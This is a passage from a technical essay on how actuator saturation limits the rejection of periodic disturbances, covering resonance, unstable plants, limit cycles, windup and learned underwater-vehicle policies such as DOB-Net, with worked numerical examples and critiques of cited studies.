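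The record of applied actions does not show this. The demand ratio is still 1.4, the square wave still has a saturation share of 100%, and the record is only stretched in time. Suppose the job allows an error of 0.2 metres. The best possible excursion is 0.13 metres in 4-second waves, so a good policy passes, but it is 0.54 metres in 8-second waves, so every controller fails.

Slow waves also take longer to test. Lu and Liu's runs lasted 10 seconds, and their main error measure was the largest error in the last 2.5 seconds. That window covers less than a third of an 8-second wave, so it can miss the largest error in the cycle.

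### Resonance

Many plants have something that pulls them back towards a resting position, such as a mooring line, the stiffness of a beam or the steel frame of a building. Such a plant swings by itself at a natural frequency of √(k/m) radians per second, where k is the spring stiffness. A periodic force at this frequency builds up a large motion because it always pushes the plant in the direction it is already moving. A change in the disturbance is therefore dangerous when it brings the disturbance closer to the natural frequency, whether that makes it slower or faster.

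The easiest way to find the ceiling is to count energy over one cycle in which the plant swings a distance X each way:

- The disturbance, with peak force F, puts in πFX.
- The actuator removes the most energy if it always pushes at full force against the motion. The plant travels 4X per cycle, so the actuator removes 4u_max X.
- Damping removes 2πζkX². The damping ratio ζ measures how quickly the plant's own swinging dies away, and 0.02 is typical of a lightly damped structure.

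In a steady swing, the energy going in equals the energy going out. Solving for X gives

X = (F − 4u_max/π)/(2ζk)

The threshold is again a demand ratio of 4/π, but exceeding it has a much larger effect because the leftover force is multiplied by 1/(2ζ), which is 25 when ζ is 0.02. The table gives the swing in static deflections. One static deflection is u_max/k, the distance that the actuator's full force would hold the spring away from rest.

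| Demand ratio | No control | Equal and opposite, then clipped | Full force against the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 30 | 2.4 | near 0 |
| 1.4 | 35 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| 1.6 | 40 | 10.4 | 8.2 |

At a ratio of 1.2 the formula gives a negative number, which means the actuator can remove more energy than the disturbance supplies. The swing then shrinks until only harmonics are left, measuring a few hundredths of a static deflection. At 1.3 the best achievable swing is about 0.7 static deflections, and at 1.4 it is nearly five times that, although the disturbance is only 8% stronger. A small, steady swing in a test at 1.3 would give an engineer little reason to expect this increase.

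An experiment on friction supports the formula. In *Effect of sliding friction in harmonic oscillators*, Vitorino, Vieira and Rodrigues (2017) derived the same expression for an object rubbing against a surface. In their model, sliding friction has a constant size and always opposes the motion, as the ideal actuator's force does. They pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope against a vibrating quartz tuning fork and estimated the friction in two ways, from the fork's response to different driving frequencies and from how it came to rest when the driving stopped. The two estimates agreed well. The model failed only when the fork was almost still and the tip may have been sticking to it. A real actuator has other problems near standstill, such as switching delays, so the "near 0" in the table is optimistic.

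Without damping, there may be no steady swing to calculate. In *Harmonic oscillators at resonance, perturbed by a non-linear friction force*, Korman and Li (2016) proved that a certain oscillator, driven at its natural frequency and resisted only by a friction-like term, has a repeating motion if and only if the forcing stays below a threshold. Part of their proof also applies to a limited actuator. When the equation of motion is multiplied by a sine at the natural frequency and integrated over one cycle, the inertia and spring terms cancel for any repeating motion. The remaining balance between the disturbance and the actuator requires πF ≤ 4u_max. Above that limit, the swing keeps growing whatever the controller does. At a demand ratio of 1.4, it grows by at least 0.4 static deflections per cycle on average.

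Inequalities of this kind can rule out a motion without proving that one exists. For example, Korman and Li studied a related problem in which the oscillator has to be at zero at two fixed times. The corresponding inequality is still necessary there, but they found no solution numerically for most of the forces that satisfy it. For the limited actuator, existence is easy to prove, because an engineer can write down a thrust pattern that cancels the fundamental at any ratio up to 4/π.

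### When full-force switching makes things worse

Harmonics were harmless on the free platform and at resonance because the plant barely responded to them, but not when one of them is at the natural frequency. For example, the same lightly damped plant could face a wave at a third of its natural frequency, again with a demand ratio of 1.4. The wave is too slow to cause resonance, and without control the plant swings by about 1.6 static deflections.

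A square wave in time with this disturbance would cancel most of the fundamental, but its third harmonic is at exactly the natural frequency and has an amplitude of 0.42u_max. Amplified 25 times, that harmonic produces a swing of 10.6 static deflections, nearly seven times the swing with the actuator turned off. Even the clipped sine produces about 3.6. A pure sine whose peak just reaches the limit leaves a swing of 0.45 static deflections.

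Vitorino and colleagues drove their tuning fork at a third of its natural frequency with the tip pressed against it, and the fork responded at its natural frequency. They took this as strong evidence that the friction acts on the fork as a series of harmonics.

A controller with good feedback would detect the growing vibration and change its thrust, so the figure of 10.6 applies only to a controller that keeps the same rhythm despite the vibration. Still, the example shows that no rule about saturation holds for every plant. At a demand ratio of 1.4, constant switching is the best response for the free platform, but on a flexible structure it can be worse than doing nothing.

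### Plants that can run away

So far, too weak an actuator has meant a larger error. On an unstable plant it can mean losing the plant altogether. A pole balanced on a cart is the usual example: the further it leans, the faster it falls. The simplest model is

dx/dt = ax + u + d

where x is the distance from balance and a is a positive number that sets how fast a small error grows. With no disturbance, the best that the actuator can do at a positive x is to push with −u_max. This moves x back towards zero only if ax is less than u_max. The plant is therefore recoverable while x is between −u_max/a and u_max/a, and beyond those points it runs away even under full force in the right direction.

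If a = 1 per second and the limit is still 2, in matching units, the recoverable region runs from −2 to 2. The controller can return to balance from x = 1.9. Starting from x = 2.2, x exceeds 6 after three seconds, even with the actuator pushing back at its limit the whole time.

Hu and Lin (2001), in *Null Controllability*, call this set of states the null controllable region. It contains every state from which some input within the limits can bring the plant to rest at its target in a finite time. Lin, Qiu and Hu (2002) describe the region for general linear plants in *An explicit description of null controllable regions of linear systems*. Sontag (1982), in *Small input controllability*, proved algebraically that limited inputs can bring a linear plant to rest from every state if and only if unlimited inputs could do so and none of the plant's natural motions grows exponentially. The free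 platform and the plant on a spring both pass this test, so in still water even a tiny thruster would eventually bring them to rest at their targets. The pole fails it, so a limited actuator cannot bring it to rest from every state.

A periodic disturbance uses up some of the recoverable region. An early push matters more than a late one because the plant has longer to amplify it, so each push at time t counts with a weight of e^(−at). The plant stays bounded only if three quantities add up to zero: the starting position, the weighted total of all future disturbance, and the weighted total of all future control. The control total can be anything up to u_max/a in size. For a sine disturbance of amplitude D, the total depends on the phase at the start, and at the worst phase it is D/√(a² + ω²). A plant that starts at x = 0 can therefore be saved from every phase if

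D < u_max √(1 + ω²/a²)

This assumes a controller that knows the whole disturbance in advance. Such a controller can start pushing against a wave before it arrives, which lets it withstand a force larger than its actuator can produce. A controller without that knowledge can withstand less, and a disturbance that can push in one direction indefinitely is harder to withstand than any sine wave with the same peak force.

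With a = 1, a wave with a 4-second period satisfies the condition up to a demand ratio of 1.86. This limit falls to 1.27 for an 8-second period and approaches 1 for very slow waves. At a ratio of 1.4, a controller can therefore withstand a 4-second wave from any starting phase, but with an 8-second wave even a controller with perfect foresight fails from about 27% of starting phases. Doubling the period in this way quadrupled the error on the free platform, but here a handful of test runs could easily miss the failure because nearly three quarters of the starting phases are safe.

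Hu and Lin (2004), in *Output regulation of linear systems with bounded continuous feedback*, model the disturbance as the output of an imaginary generator. They find that the unstable part of the plant determines which combinations of plant state and generator state allow a limited controller to drive the error to zero. Lin, Stoorvogel and Saberi, in *Output regulation for linear systems subject to input saturation*, argue for a semiglobal approach, in which the designer chooses a bounded set of starting states and then builds a controller that works from all of them. For passive plants, which cannot generate energy of their own, *Output Regulation for Impedance Passive Systems with Input Saturation* (2025) proves under stated assumptions that a control law can reject disturbances despite saturation. It applies the result to heat flow and to a vibrating medium controlled only at its edge.

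These results concern zero error, which is a stricter goal than keeping the plant bounded. The 1-kilogram platform cannot achieve it when the demand ratio is above 1. For unstable plants, Wada, Sugiyama and Saeki note that no limited feedback law can regulate the error from every starting state. They calculate a region of starting states from which regulation is possible, design a controller for it, and check the method in a simulation and an experiment.

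## What goes wrong in the loop when the frequency changes?

The upper limits calculated above assume a controller that pushes at exactly the right moments. A real policy has to time its pushes using measurements that depend partly on its own earlier pushes. When a wave has an unfamiliar frequency, this loop can perform far worse than the actuator's best possible performance, even if the thrusters are stronger than the wave.

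### A gain that falls as the motion grows

A controller's gain is the size of its command per unit of error, such as 10 newtons for each metre off target. While the controller is saturated, its gain for small changes in error is zero, but it still has some gain over a whole cycle. The clipped-sine formula gives the share of the commanded fundamental that reaches the plant, and engineers treat that share as an effective gain.

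| Peak command ÷ control limit | Effective gain, as share of the designed gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 13% |

The controller's effective gain is therefore lower in large motions than in small ones. A pole on a cart needs a minimum gain to stay upright, so it may fall if a large swing reduces the effective gain below that minimum.

A loop with a delay also has a maximum gain, above which its late corrections make each swing larger than the last. If the gain is twice this maximum, the oscillation grows until the command peaks at about 2.5 times the actuator's limit. At that size the effective gain has halved, so the oscillation stops growing and continues as what engineers call a limit cycle. A limit cycle needs no periodic disturbance to sustain it, and its frequency depends on the loop. Biannic writes in *Limit-cycles prevention via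 multiple H∞ constraints with an application to anti-windup design* that limits on an actuator's output and speed often cause unwanted limit cycles.

Gelb and Vander Velde, in *Multiple-input describing functions and nonlinear system design*, cover these oscillations in a chapter called *Steady-State Oscillations in Nonlinear Systems*. They look for an amplitude A and an angular frequency ω that satisfy

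N(A) L(jω) = −1

where N is the effective gain and L describes how the rest of the loop changes the size and timing of a sine wave. When the equation holds, a sine that travels once around the loop comes back unchanged and so keeps itself going. Some loops have several solutions. In one of the chapter's examples, a saturating loop has two stable limit cycles, and a large enough knock moves it from one to the other. It doesn't return when the knock is over.

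The effective gain describes only how clipping changes a sine wave. *Nonlinear Oscillatory Response of Automated Vehicle Car-following* (2025) applies the method to self-driving cars with limited acceleration. It describes the closed loop as much more complex, because the clipped signal becomes part of the next input.

### Two steady responses to the same wave

One result of this feedback is jump resonance, in which the same plant, controller and wave have two possible steady responses and the history of the motion determines which one occurs. On a plant with a resonance, saturation bends the resonance peak towards lower frequencies, so over a range of frequencies the plant can settle into either a small swing or a large one. The size of the swing jumps at one frequency when an engineer slowly raises the test frequency, and at a different one when they lower it. Gelb and Vander Velde note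 that a third solution between the two is unstable and never appears in experiments.

Their most useful example for present purposes is close to the 1-kilogram platform. The controller moves a free mass with full force only, and it uses the rule that brings an undisturbed mass to rest on its target in the shortest time. With x for the distance from the target, v for the speed and a for full thrust divided by mass, the thrust reverses when

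x + v|v|/(2a)

changes sign. That is the point where full braking would stop the mass exactly on target. In the example the target itself moves in a sine wave, and following it takes the same forces as holding still against a sine-shaped push.

The approximation, which ignores harmonics, gives a single steady response with zero error below a demand ratio of 0.56. Between 0.56 and 1.27, it gives three solutions, one with zero error and two with nonzero error. Including harmonics raises the lower end of this range to about 0.76, but responses with zero and nonzero error still coexist above it.

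At a ratio of 0.9, the platform's 2-newton thrusters work against a 1.8-newton wave with a 4-second period. If the platform starts at rest on its target, it stays there while the thrusters switch rapidly between their two extremes. If it starts with a large enough swing, it settles into a motion of 1.1 metres each way, compared with the 0.73 metres the wave would cause with the thrusters off. The rule times its braking as if there were no wave, so once the platform is moving, the thrust lags the wave by 73 degrees.

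A period of rough water can start the platform swinging. If the ratio rises above 1.27 and then slowly falls, the platform keeps swinging until the ratio is below about 0.76. The saturation share is 100% in both steady responses, so it cannot be used to tell a platform at rest from one swinging more than a metre.

Limits on an actuator's speed can have the same effect. Marino and Sodja (2026), in *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems*, analysed a simple loop with a 1-degree input and an actuator limited to 5 degrees per second. With a gain of 10, the loop had several steady responses in a narrow frequency band near 0.9 cycles per second. With a gain of 1, it had only one steady response until they also limited the actuator's acceleration. Several then appeared for acceleration limits between 20 and 100 degrees per second squared, but not for the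 tightest or loosest limits they tried.

The same paper also models an aircraft that moves its control surfaces to reduce gust loads. The aircraft had several jump resonances, and some of its possible responses lay on branches unconnected to the ordinary one. A slow frequency sweep that starts on the ordinary branch will not reach these others, though a sudden gust might.

*Data-driven harmonic output regulation of a class of nonlinear systems* (2024) defines a system as convergent if, for each permitted input, it approaches the same bounded response from any starting state. Under the paper's sufficient condition, the response to a periodic input also has the same period as the input. A successful test from one starting state would then be evidence about all of them. Without convergence, the engineer has to repeat the test from different starting states.

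### Force that arrives late

Timing can spoil a saturated controller even when only one steady response exists. Return to the 2.8-newton wave and the 2-newton thrusters, whose full-force square wave has a fundamental of 2.55 newtons. If the thrust lags the ideal timing by an angle δ, the fundamental left over is

√(2.8² + 2.55² − 2 × 2.8 × 2.55 × cos δ)

With perfect timing, the leftover force is 0.25 newtons. A lag of 30 degrees, or a twelfth of a cycle, raises it to 1.4 newtons, more than five times as much. The thrust stops helping when cos δ = 2.55/(2 × 2.8), at about 63 degrees, and at larger lags the leftover force is greater than it would be with the thrusters off.

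Most lags in the loop last a fixed time, so they cause a larger phase lag at higher frequencies. Sensor filtering, computation and propeller spin-up might together take a third of a second, which is 30 degrees of a 4-second wave and 60 degrees of a 2-second wave.

| Wave period | Lag | Leftover force | Swing, late thrust | Swing, perfect timing | Swing, thrusters off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 15° | 0.7 N | 1.20 m | 0.41 m | 4.54 m |
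| 4 s | 30° | 1.4 N | 0.57 m | 0.10 m | 1.13 m |
| 2 s | 60° | 2.7 N | 0.27 m | 0.03 m | 0.28 m |
| 1.5 s | 80° | 3.4 N | 0.20 m | 0.01 m | 0.16 m |

These swings count only the fundamental and leave out any initial drift. In the late-thrust column, the error keeps shrinking as the waves get faster because of the platform's inertia. By the time the wave period falls to 2 seconds, the thrusters achieve almost nothing, and at 1.5 seconds they increase the error. A test that reports only position error would miss this, so it needs a comparison run with the thrusters off. Inertia would not reduce the error in this way for a structure with a natural period of 2 seconds.

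Training can teach a policy to push early to make up for the lag. Whether this still works at a new frequency depends on what the policy learned. If it predicts the wave a third of a second ahead, the correction works at any period. If it has only learned to push 30 degrees early, which is equivalent in 4-second waves, it will be 30 degrees late in 2-second waves and 15 degrees early in 8-second waves. Scores from 4-second waves can't show which of these the policy learned.

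An actuator with limited speed adds a lag that grows with the frequency and size of the command. In Marino and Sodja's formulas for a sine-shaped command, an actuator that can move at only half the speed the command requires produces a triangular wave about 38 degrees late. Doubling the frequency raises the lag to about 67 degrees and halves the size of the output. Marino and Sodja also connect rate limits with the pilot-induced oscillations behind accidents to two fighter aircraft, the Gripen and the YF-22, though in those cases a human pilot was part of the loop.

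Raising the gain does not fix the problem. Sarhadi (2026), in *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation*, quotes a 1961 NASA report on the F-104A's yaw damper, which was meant to steady the aircraft's nose. With a high gain, the control surface reached its limits in both deflection and speed, and the damper became completely ineffective. Later flights, with a lower gain and a control surface that could move twice as fast, went markedly better.

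### Memory that no longer matches the plant

A controller with memory can go on making mistakes after the actuator has come off its limit. The classic case is an integrator, which adds up past errors so that a small but persistent error eventually produces a large correction. Mishra and colleagues write the update as

I(next) = I + e Δt

where e is the current error and Δt the time between updates. The controller then adds a multiple of I to its command. During saturation, the error persists however large the command is, so I keeps growing. When the wave eases, the controller goes on pushing the old way until errors in the opposite direction have cancelled the surplus. This is windup, and Mishra and colleagues describe long recoveries and overshoot as its usual signs.

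Slower waves make windup worse because the platform swings farther and each swing lasts longer. Suppose an uncancelled force swings the free platform 0.4 metres each way in 4-second waves, and the controller adds 4 newtons for every metre-second in the integrator. Half a cycle of error then changes the command by 2 newtons, which is the thrusters' limit. In 8-second waves, the same force produces a swing four times as large that lasts twice as long, so the command changes by eight times as much, about 16 newtons.

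Windup can occur without an integrator. Sarhadi defines it more broadly as a mismatch between the controller's output and its internal state during saturation, and notes that slow or unstable dynamics can also cause it. He simulated the steering of a small underwater vehicle whose rudder was limited to an angle of 20 degrees and a rate of 30 degrees per second. Three controllers with saturation protection, one of which had no integrator, followed a series of abrupt heading changes, while the unprotected versions all became unstable. Although the test used heading changes rather than waves, it shows how much the handling of saturation can matter.

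A disturbance observer can wind up too. It estimates the outside force by subtracting the controller's force from the total force implied by the motion. Suppose a wave pushes the 1-kilogram platform with −2.8 newtons, the controller commands +5 newtons and the thrusters deliver +2. The platform accelerates at −0.8 metres per second squared, so the total force is −0.8 newtons. An observer that subtracts the delivered force correctly estimates the wave's force as −0.8 − 2 = −2.8 newtons, while one that subtracts the commanded force gets −0.8 − 5 = −5.8 newtons, an error of 3 newtons.

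If the controller tries to cancel the estimated wave, it commands 5.8 newtons. The thrusters still deliver 2, and the next estimate is −6.6. The estimate grows by 0.8 newtons at every update, as an integrator would, until the wave changes direction. Clipping the command before the observer receives it removes this error. A policy that ends in tanh never commands more than the limit, but its observer will still be wrong if a thruster is slow or has lost some of its power.

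A recurrent policy, which carries an internal state from one time step to the next, has a less visible form of the problem. It learned how to update that state from certain histories of motion and action during training, and a new frequency produces different histories.

In *BoBDeLaN*, Schulze, Shenoy and colleagues (2026) measured how one learned memory responds to different frequencies, using a robot arm that picks up unknown loads. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, condenses the last 15 measurements of joint position, speed and unexplained torque into ten numbers called the context. A learned model uses the context to predict the torque the arm needs, and a planner uses the model to choose the arm's movements.

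The researchers took 12 recordings from the real arm and added a sine wave to the torque reading of one joint at a time, at 16 frequencies from 0.2 to 24 cycles per second. The sine wave's amplitude was half the reading's normal variation in training. A filter in front of the network, meant to remove fast signals, cuts those at 5 cycles per second to about a seventh. Even so, the LSTM's context was most sensitive near 5 cycles per second, which an engineer who tested only slow signals would not have expected.

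They compared it with a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) behind the same filter. The REN's construction guarantees throughout training that the effect of its starting state decays exponentially and that, over any period, the change in context is at most a fixed multiple, here 0.5, of the change in the filtered input. Both changes are measured as the square root of the summed squares. The REN's measured response fell off at high frequencies and had no peak at 5.

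The researchers then ran the arm on a 26-second task with two dumbbells, adding false signals at 5 and 10 cycles per second to the torque readings of five joints. Only the input to the memory changed, and no outside force acted on the arm.

| | LSTM, clean | LSTM, false signal | REN, clean | REN, false signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position error (rad) | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| Speed error (rad/s) | 0.071 | 0.317 | 0.042 | 0.055 |
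| Torque prediction error (N·m) | 1.85 | 4.00 | 0.97 | 1.31 |
| Acceleration (rad/s²) | 2.35 | 13.78 | 1.13 | 1.70 |

The false signal made the LSTM-controlled arm shake, with nearly six times the acceleration, but its position error barely changed and was still smaller than the REN's. The REN was smoother but less accurate in position, so the choice between them depends on which matters more for the job. Measuring only position error would have missed the difference in shaking.

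This is good evidence that a trained memory can have a weak spot at a particular frequency. The experiment was not designed to produce saturation, so it is not evidence about that, and it tested a planner with a learned model rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The REN's guarantee only limits changes in the context, and Schulze and colleagues state that their results do not establish stability or tracking accuracy for the whole loop.

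### Two waves at once

In a linear system, the response to two waves together is the sum of the responses to each one alone. This property, called superposition, is why a set of single-frequency tests can describe a linear system completely, but it fails when an actuator limit clips the signal.

The simplest failure is that the actuator can't produce enough force. A 2-newton thruster can exactly cancel either of two 1.5-newton waves alone, but together the waves peak at up to 3 newtons, which is 1.5 times the thruster's limit (a demand ratio of 1.5).

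A large wave can also weaken the response to a small one. Suppose a controller counters the 2.8-newton wave with an equal and opposite command, which keeps the thrusters saturated 49% of the time. When a faster 0.1-newton ripple is added, the controller adds the right command to cancel it, but this addition reaches the plant only while the thrusters are off their limits. On average, about half of the ripple therefore remains uncancelled. If the ripple were the only disturbance, the same controller would cancel all of it. A controller that always uses full thrust can respond to the ripple only by changing when it switches.

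Clipping a signal that contains two frequencies also creates new ones. A clipped sine at 0.25 cycles per second contains that frequency and its odd multiples, such as 0.75 and 1.25. One at 0.35 contains 0.35 and its odd multiples, such as 1.05 and 1.75. When both sines pass through the clip together, the output also includes combinations such as 2 × 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.45. A structure with a natural frequency of 0.45 could pass a test at each frequency alone but resonate when both are present. Gelb and Vander Velde add that a sine-shaped input can start a limit cycle in some systems that otherwise have none, and can stop one in others.

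### Why a built-in model of the wave is not enough

Control theory has an exact answer to periodic disturbances for linear systems. The internal model principle, which dates from 1976, states that a controller can drive the error to zero, and keep doing so when the plant differs slightly from its model, only if the controller contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For a constant force, the copy is an integrator. For a sine wave of angular frequency ω, it is an oscillator with two internal values, p and q:

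dp/dt = ωq

dq/dt = −ωp + e

With zero error, p and q keep oscillating at ω forever, and the controller uses them to produce the cancelling force. If the loop is stable, any remaining error at that frequency builds the oscillation up until the error is gone. At other frequencies the oscillator has only a finite effect, so some error remains. A controller built for a 4-second wave is therefore not guaranteed to cancel a 5-second one. Lu and Liu's trained policy, whose internal states cycled in step with the waves, may have learned something similar, but its training didn't guarantee that those states would match every wave frequency.

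Saturation removes the guarantee even at the correct frequency. If the demand ratio is above 1, no controller can make the error zero. The oscillator still receives the error, and an error of constant amplitude E makes p and q grow by E/2 every second without limit. This is windup again, as an oscillation. When the waves weaken, the controller keeps commanding a large force at the old frequency until the stored oscillation dies down. Clipping also produces harmonics, and a single oscillator has no copy of them.

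The point applies to other designs whose proofs assume that the actuator never clips the command. *Achieving Performance and Safety in Large Scale Systems with Saturation* (2020) builds a controller for disturbances of a known maximum size. The paper states that without this bound, the controller no longer produces the specified response once the actuator clips the command. It then modifies the controller so that performance degrades gracefully.

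### What a saturated loop is good at ignoring

Saturation also protects the plant from some errors. If a policy commands 5 newtons but the thrusters can deliver only 2, a sensor error that changes the command by 0.2 newtons has no effect. The error matters only near the moment when the thrust reverses. For a sine-shaped command with a 5-newton peak and a 4-second period, it shifts that moment by about 0.025 seconds, or 2 degrees. The leftover force on the platform rises only slightly, from 0.25 to about 0.27 newtons.

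The platform's inertia also filters out rapid switching, as Seyde and colleagues suggested for their robots. If the thrusters switched between their extremes at 10 cycles per second, the platform would move less than a millimetre each way. Neither effect protects against a steady lag, because a lag shifts every reversal in the same direction and leaves an error at the wave's much lower frequency.

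## Do policies trained against overpowering waves cope with new ones?

The most direct evidence comes from simulations, published between 2018 and 2023, of small underwater vehicles in waves stronger than their thrusters. Wenjie Lu is an author of four of the five works and co-supervised the fifth, a doctoral thesis, so they form a single line of research. The trained policies coped fairly well with new waves within the range they were trained on, and less well with forces recorded in real water. It is hard to tell how much of that drop in performance occurred because the forces were unfamiliar.

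### Why the policy needs a memory

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what happens next. An overpowering wave violates this assumption. The vehicle in most of these studies has a mass of 60 kilograms, and its policy receives its position and speed but not the wave force. Suppose the vehicle is at rest and its thrusters push forwards with 120 newtons. A wave force of 150 newtons backwards accelerates it backwards at 0.5 metres per second squared, while the same force forwards accelerates it forwards at 4.5 metres per second squared. The policy receives the same state and takes the same action in both cases, but the vehicle accelerates in opposite directions. Researchers call such a task partially observed.

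A policy can treat weak, irregular pushes as noise and still do well on average. Waves are strong and change smoothly, so the vehicle's recent motion helps predict the next push. Wang, Lu and Liu added a short history of past states and actions to the policy's input in *Excessive Disturbance Rejection Control of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle using Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

Past actions let the policy subtract the thruster force from the net force to work out the wave force, as a disturbance observer does. If the vehicle's motion implies a net force of 30 newtons, the wave force could be 150 newtons with the thrusters at −120, or −90 newtons with the thrusters at +120. The policy could not distinguish these cases from a history of motion alone.

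Wang, Lu and Liu trained their policies on single sine waves with periods of 4 to 8 seconds. A policy without history lost little reward when the waves peaked at 50–100% of the control limits, but performed worse when the peaks exceeded them. Adding five past steps to the policy's input raised the reward for waves peaking at 100–120% and 100–150% of the limits, although the larger input slowed learning.

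The best length for the history is unclear. Shorter windows did better in the 2018 experiments, but Wang (2020) tried 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps in *Learning Based Active Rejection of Environmental Disturbances for Underwater Robots* and got the best result with 10. Ten steps cover half a second, or an eighth of a 4-second wave.

A record this short can identify a wave only if the measurements are very good. For three evenly spaced samples of a sine wave, the sum of the first and third divided by the second equals 2cos(2πΔ/T), where Δ is the time between samples and T is the period. With Δ = 0.05 seconds, the ratio is 1.9938 for a 4-second wave and 1.9985 for an 8-second one, so an error of a quarter of a percent is enough to confuse them. Using more samples helps, but a small part of one slow wave still looks much like a small part of another. Lu and Liu assume error-free measurements of position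 and speed, which makes the period much easier to infer in their simulation than on a real vehicle.

### How DOB-Net works

DOB-Net replaces the fixed window with a memory that the network learns to manage. Its design starts from the conventional disturbance observer, which updates its memory y at each step by the rule

y(new) = (1 − LΔt) y(old) + LΔt × (latest evidence)

The engineer chooses L, which sets how quickly new evidence replaces old. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common building block for networks with memory, has a similar rule:

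h(new) = (1 − z) h(old) + z × (candidate memory)

Here the network itself computes z at each step from its input and its memory, so it can learn when to update quickly and when to hold on to what it has. Wang and colleagues use two GRUs:

1. The first receives the vehicle's position and speed together with the previous action.
2. Ordinary network layers turn its memory into a code for the current wave force, with either 3 or 64 numbers.
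3. The second GRU receives these codes one after another and builds up a description of how the wave is changing.
4. The controller combines that description with the vehicle's current state and chooses a thrust along each of three axes.

A conventional observer estimates only the force currently acting on the vehicle. That may be enough when the thrusters can cancel the force, but an overpowered vehicle also has to prepare for the next push. Training adjusts the observer and controller together to raise the reward, so the signal passed between them does not have to be a force in newtons.

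Each training episode lasted 10 seconds (200 steps of 0.05 seconds). The vehicle started at a random position and speed and had to reach its target and stay there. The researchers drew new amplitudes, periods and phases for the wave's three sines in each episode, and they trained separately in the milder setting (demand ratios of about 1.0–1.2) and the stronger one (1.3–1.5). Sixteen copies of the vehicle trained in parallel in different waves, each for the equivalent of 43.4 hours, for a total of about 29 days of simulated experience.

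The comparison covered ten methods. Two were conventional controllers, one of them with a disturbance observer. One was a learned policy without memory, trained with the A2C algorithm. Four more learned policies used either a fixed window or a recurrent memory, with or without past actions. The last three were the two sizes of DOB-Net and the full-knowledge baseline.

In the milder waves, the different ways of using history earned nearly the same training reward. In the stronger waves, including past actions helped noticeably, and recurrent memory did better than a fixed window. The 64-number DOB-Net had the best results apart from the baseline. In a plotted example with strong waves, it kept the vehicle within 0.493 metres of its target for the last 2.5 seconds. These results are good evidence that memory helps against waves from the training range.

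| Test waves | Relation to training | DOB-Net's median distance, relative to baseline | Excess over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder sines | New draws from the same range | 502% | 4.0 times the baseline |
| Stronger sines | New draws from the same range | 187% | 0.9 times the baseline |
| Wave-tank recordings | Amplitudes beyond the range | 265% | 1.6 times the baseline |

### Are strong waves easier to learn?

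DOB-Net came closer to the baseline in stronger waves. Wang and colleagues suggest that the best responses to different strong waves are more alike than the best responses to different weaker ones, which would make a near-optimal policy easier to learn. If so, that would be some reason to expect the policy to cope with new waves too, as long as they were strong.

However, the ratio can fall without any such resemblance. The researchers report that stronger waves made control worse, so DOB-Net's distance from the target grew. For the ratio to fall from 502% to 187%, the baseline's distance must have grown more than 2.7-fold. If DOB-Net's excess over the baseline had stayed the same in metres, a 4.6-fold rise in the baseline's distance would explain the whole change.

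A rise of that size is plausible. If the 1-kilogram platform from earlier, with its 2-newton thrusters, is in a 4-second sine wave at a demand ratio of 1.1, a controller that knows the wave can limit the swing to about 6 millimetres. At a ratio of 1.4, above the 4/π threshold, the smallest possible swing is 130 millimetres, more than twenty times as large. The 60-kilogram vehicle faced sums of sines, so these figures don't carry over directly, but they show how quickly the baseline can worsen when the thrusters become too weak.

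The best responses to different strong waves are more similar in size, because thrust is at the limit for more of the time, but their timing still depends on the wave. Thrust that switches between full force in each direction, timed for a 4-second wave, pushes the wrong way half the time in an 8-second wave. The thrust timed for the 8-second wave uses the same two actions, but the two responses differ by twice the control limit whenever they disagree.

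Wang's thesis contains some evidence against the explanation. In an early attempt to train one policy for all the strong waveforms, Wang found that policies changed a lot from one waveform to another and that the single policy had little success. The thesis gives no figures for this attempt, so the evidence is inconclusive.

The setup behind the ratios is also uncertain. The thesis reports the same 502.31% and 186.65% but describes a different experiment, in which the vehicle also controls its heading and its horizontal limits are 112 newtons. The largest sine has an amplitude of 100–130% of the limit in the milder setting and 130–160% in the stronger one. Two smaller sines are added to it, so the combined peaks could reach 190% and 220%. Two different experiments would be very unlikely to give identical results to five digits. The figures are best treated as a rough guide until someone repeats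 the comparison.

### What the recorded waves add

For the third test, Wang and colleagues recorded the accelerations of an unpowered vehicle in a wave tank, converted them to forces and applied these to the simulated vehicle without retraining the policy. DOB-Net still beat every method except the baseline, but the vehicle strayed further from its target than in the simulated waves, and the ratio rose from 187% to 265%.

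The researchers attribute the rise to forces more varied and complex than those in training. That explanation is plausible, but the baseline complicates this comparison as well. The recordings covered a wider range of amplitudes, and if they included weaker stretches, the baseline's error would have been small there. A mixture of weak and strong waves could produce a ratio between 187% and 502% even if the recordings were no harder for the policy than its training waves. Training a second policy on similar recordings and testing both policies on the same held-out ones would measure the effect of unfamiliarity more directly.

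Wang's thesis reports a harder test with forces recorded in open water. The team fixed an unpowered robot to a bridge by a metal pole, with a force sensor in between, and recorded the forces for about two hours. DOB-Net again did better than the other methods without foresight, but Wang judged its performance unsatisfactory. Wang suggests that the policy may have had too little training on simulated waves, or that the real waves may have fallen outside the simulated range. Too little training would hurt performance even on familiar waves, so the poor result doesn't measure generalisation alone.

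### Later policies and their weak points

The thesis also describes a policy with two separately trained parts. An estimator infers the amplitude, frequency and phase of each sine from the vehicle's past motion. A formula turns these numbers into a short forecast of the wave force, and a control network uses the forecast to choose the thrust. In simulated strong waves, this design kept the vehicle within 0.233 metres of its target over the final 5 seconds of a plotted run, compared with 1.85 metres for a policy without memory. It also did better than DOB-Net. (Newer robots use explicit observers of related kinds, which the section on designs and proofs takes up.)

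The first version of Wang's design barely worked. Its estimator had been trained on runs in which the control network knew the true wave, so it had seen only the motion of a well-controlled vehicle. In use, small errors in the estimate led to badly timed thrust and then to unfamiliar motion, which made the next estimates worse. By the fourth round of training, which included runs based on the estimator's own mistakes, the design performed nearly as well as a control network that knew the true wave. An unfamiliar wave could still set off the same chain of errors, which training on familiar waves is not guaranteed to prevent.

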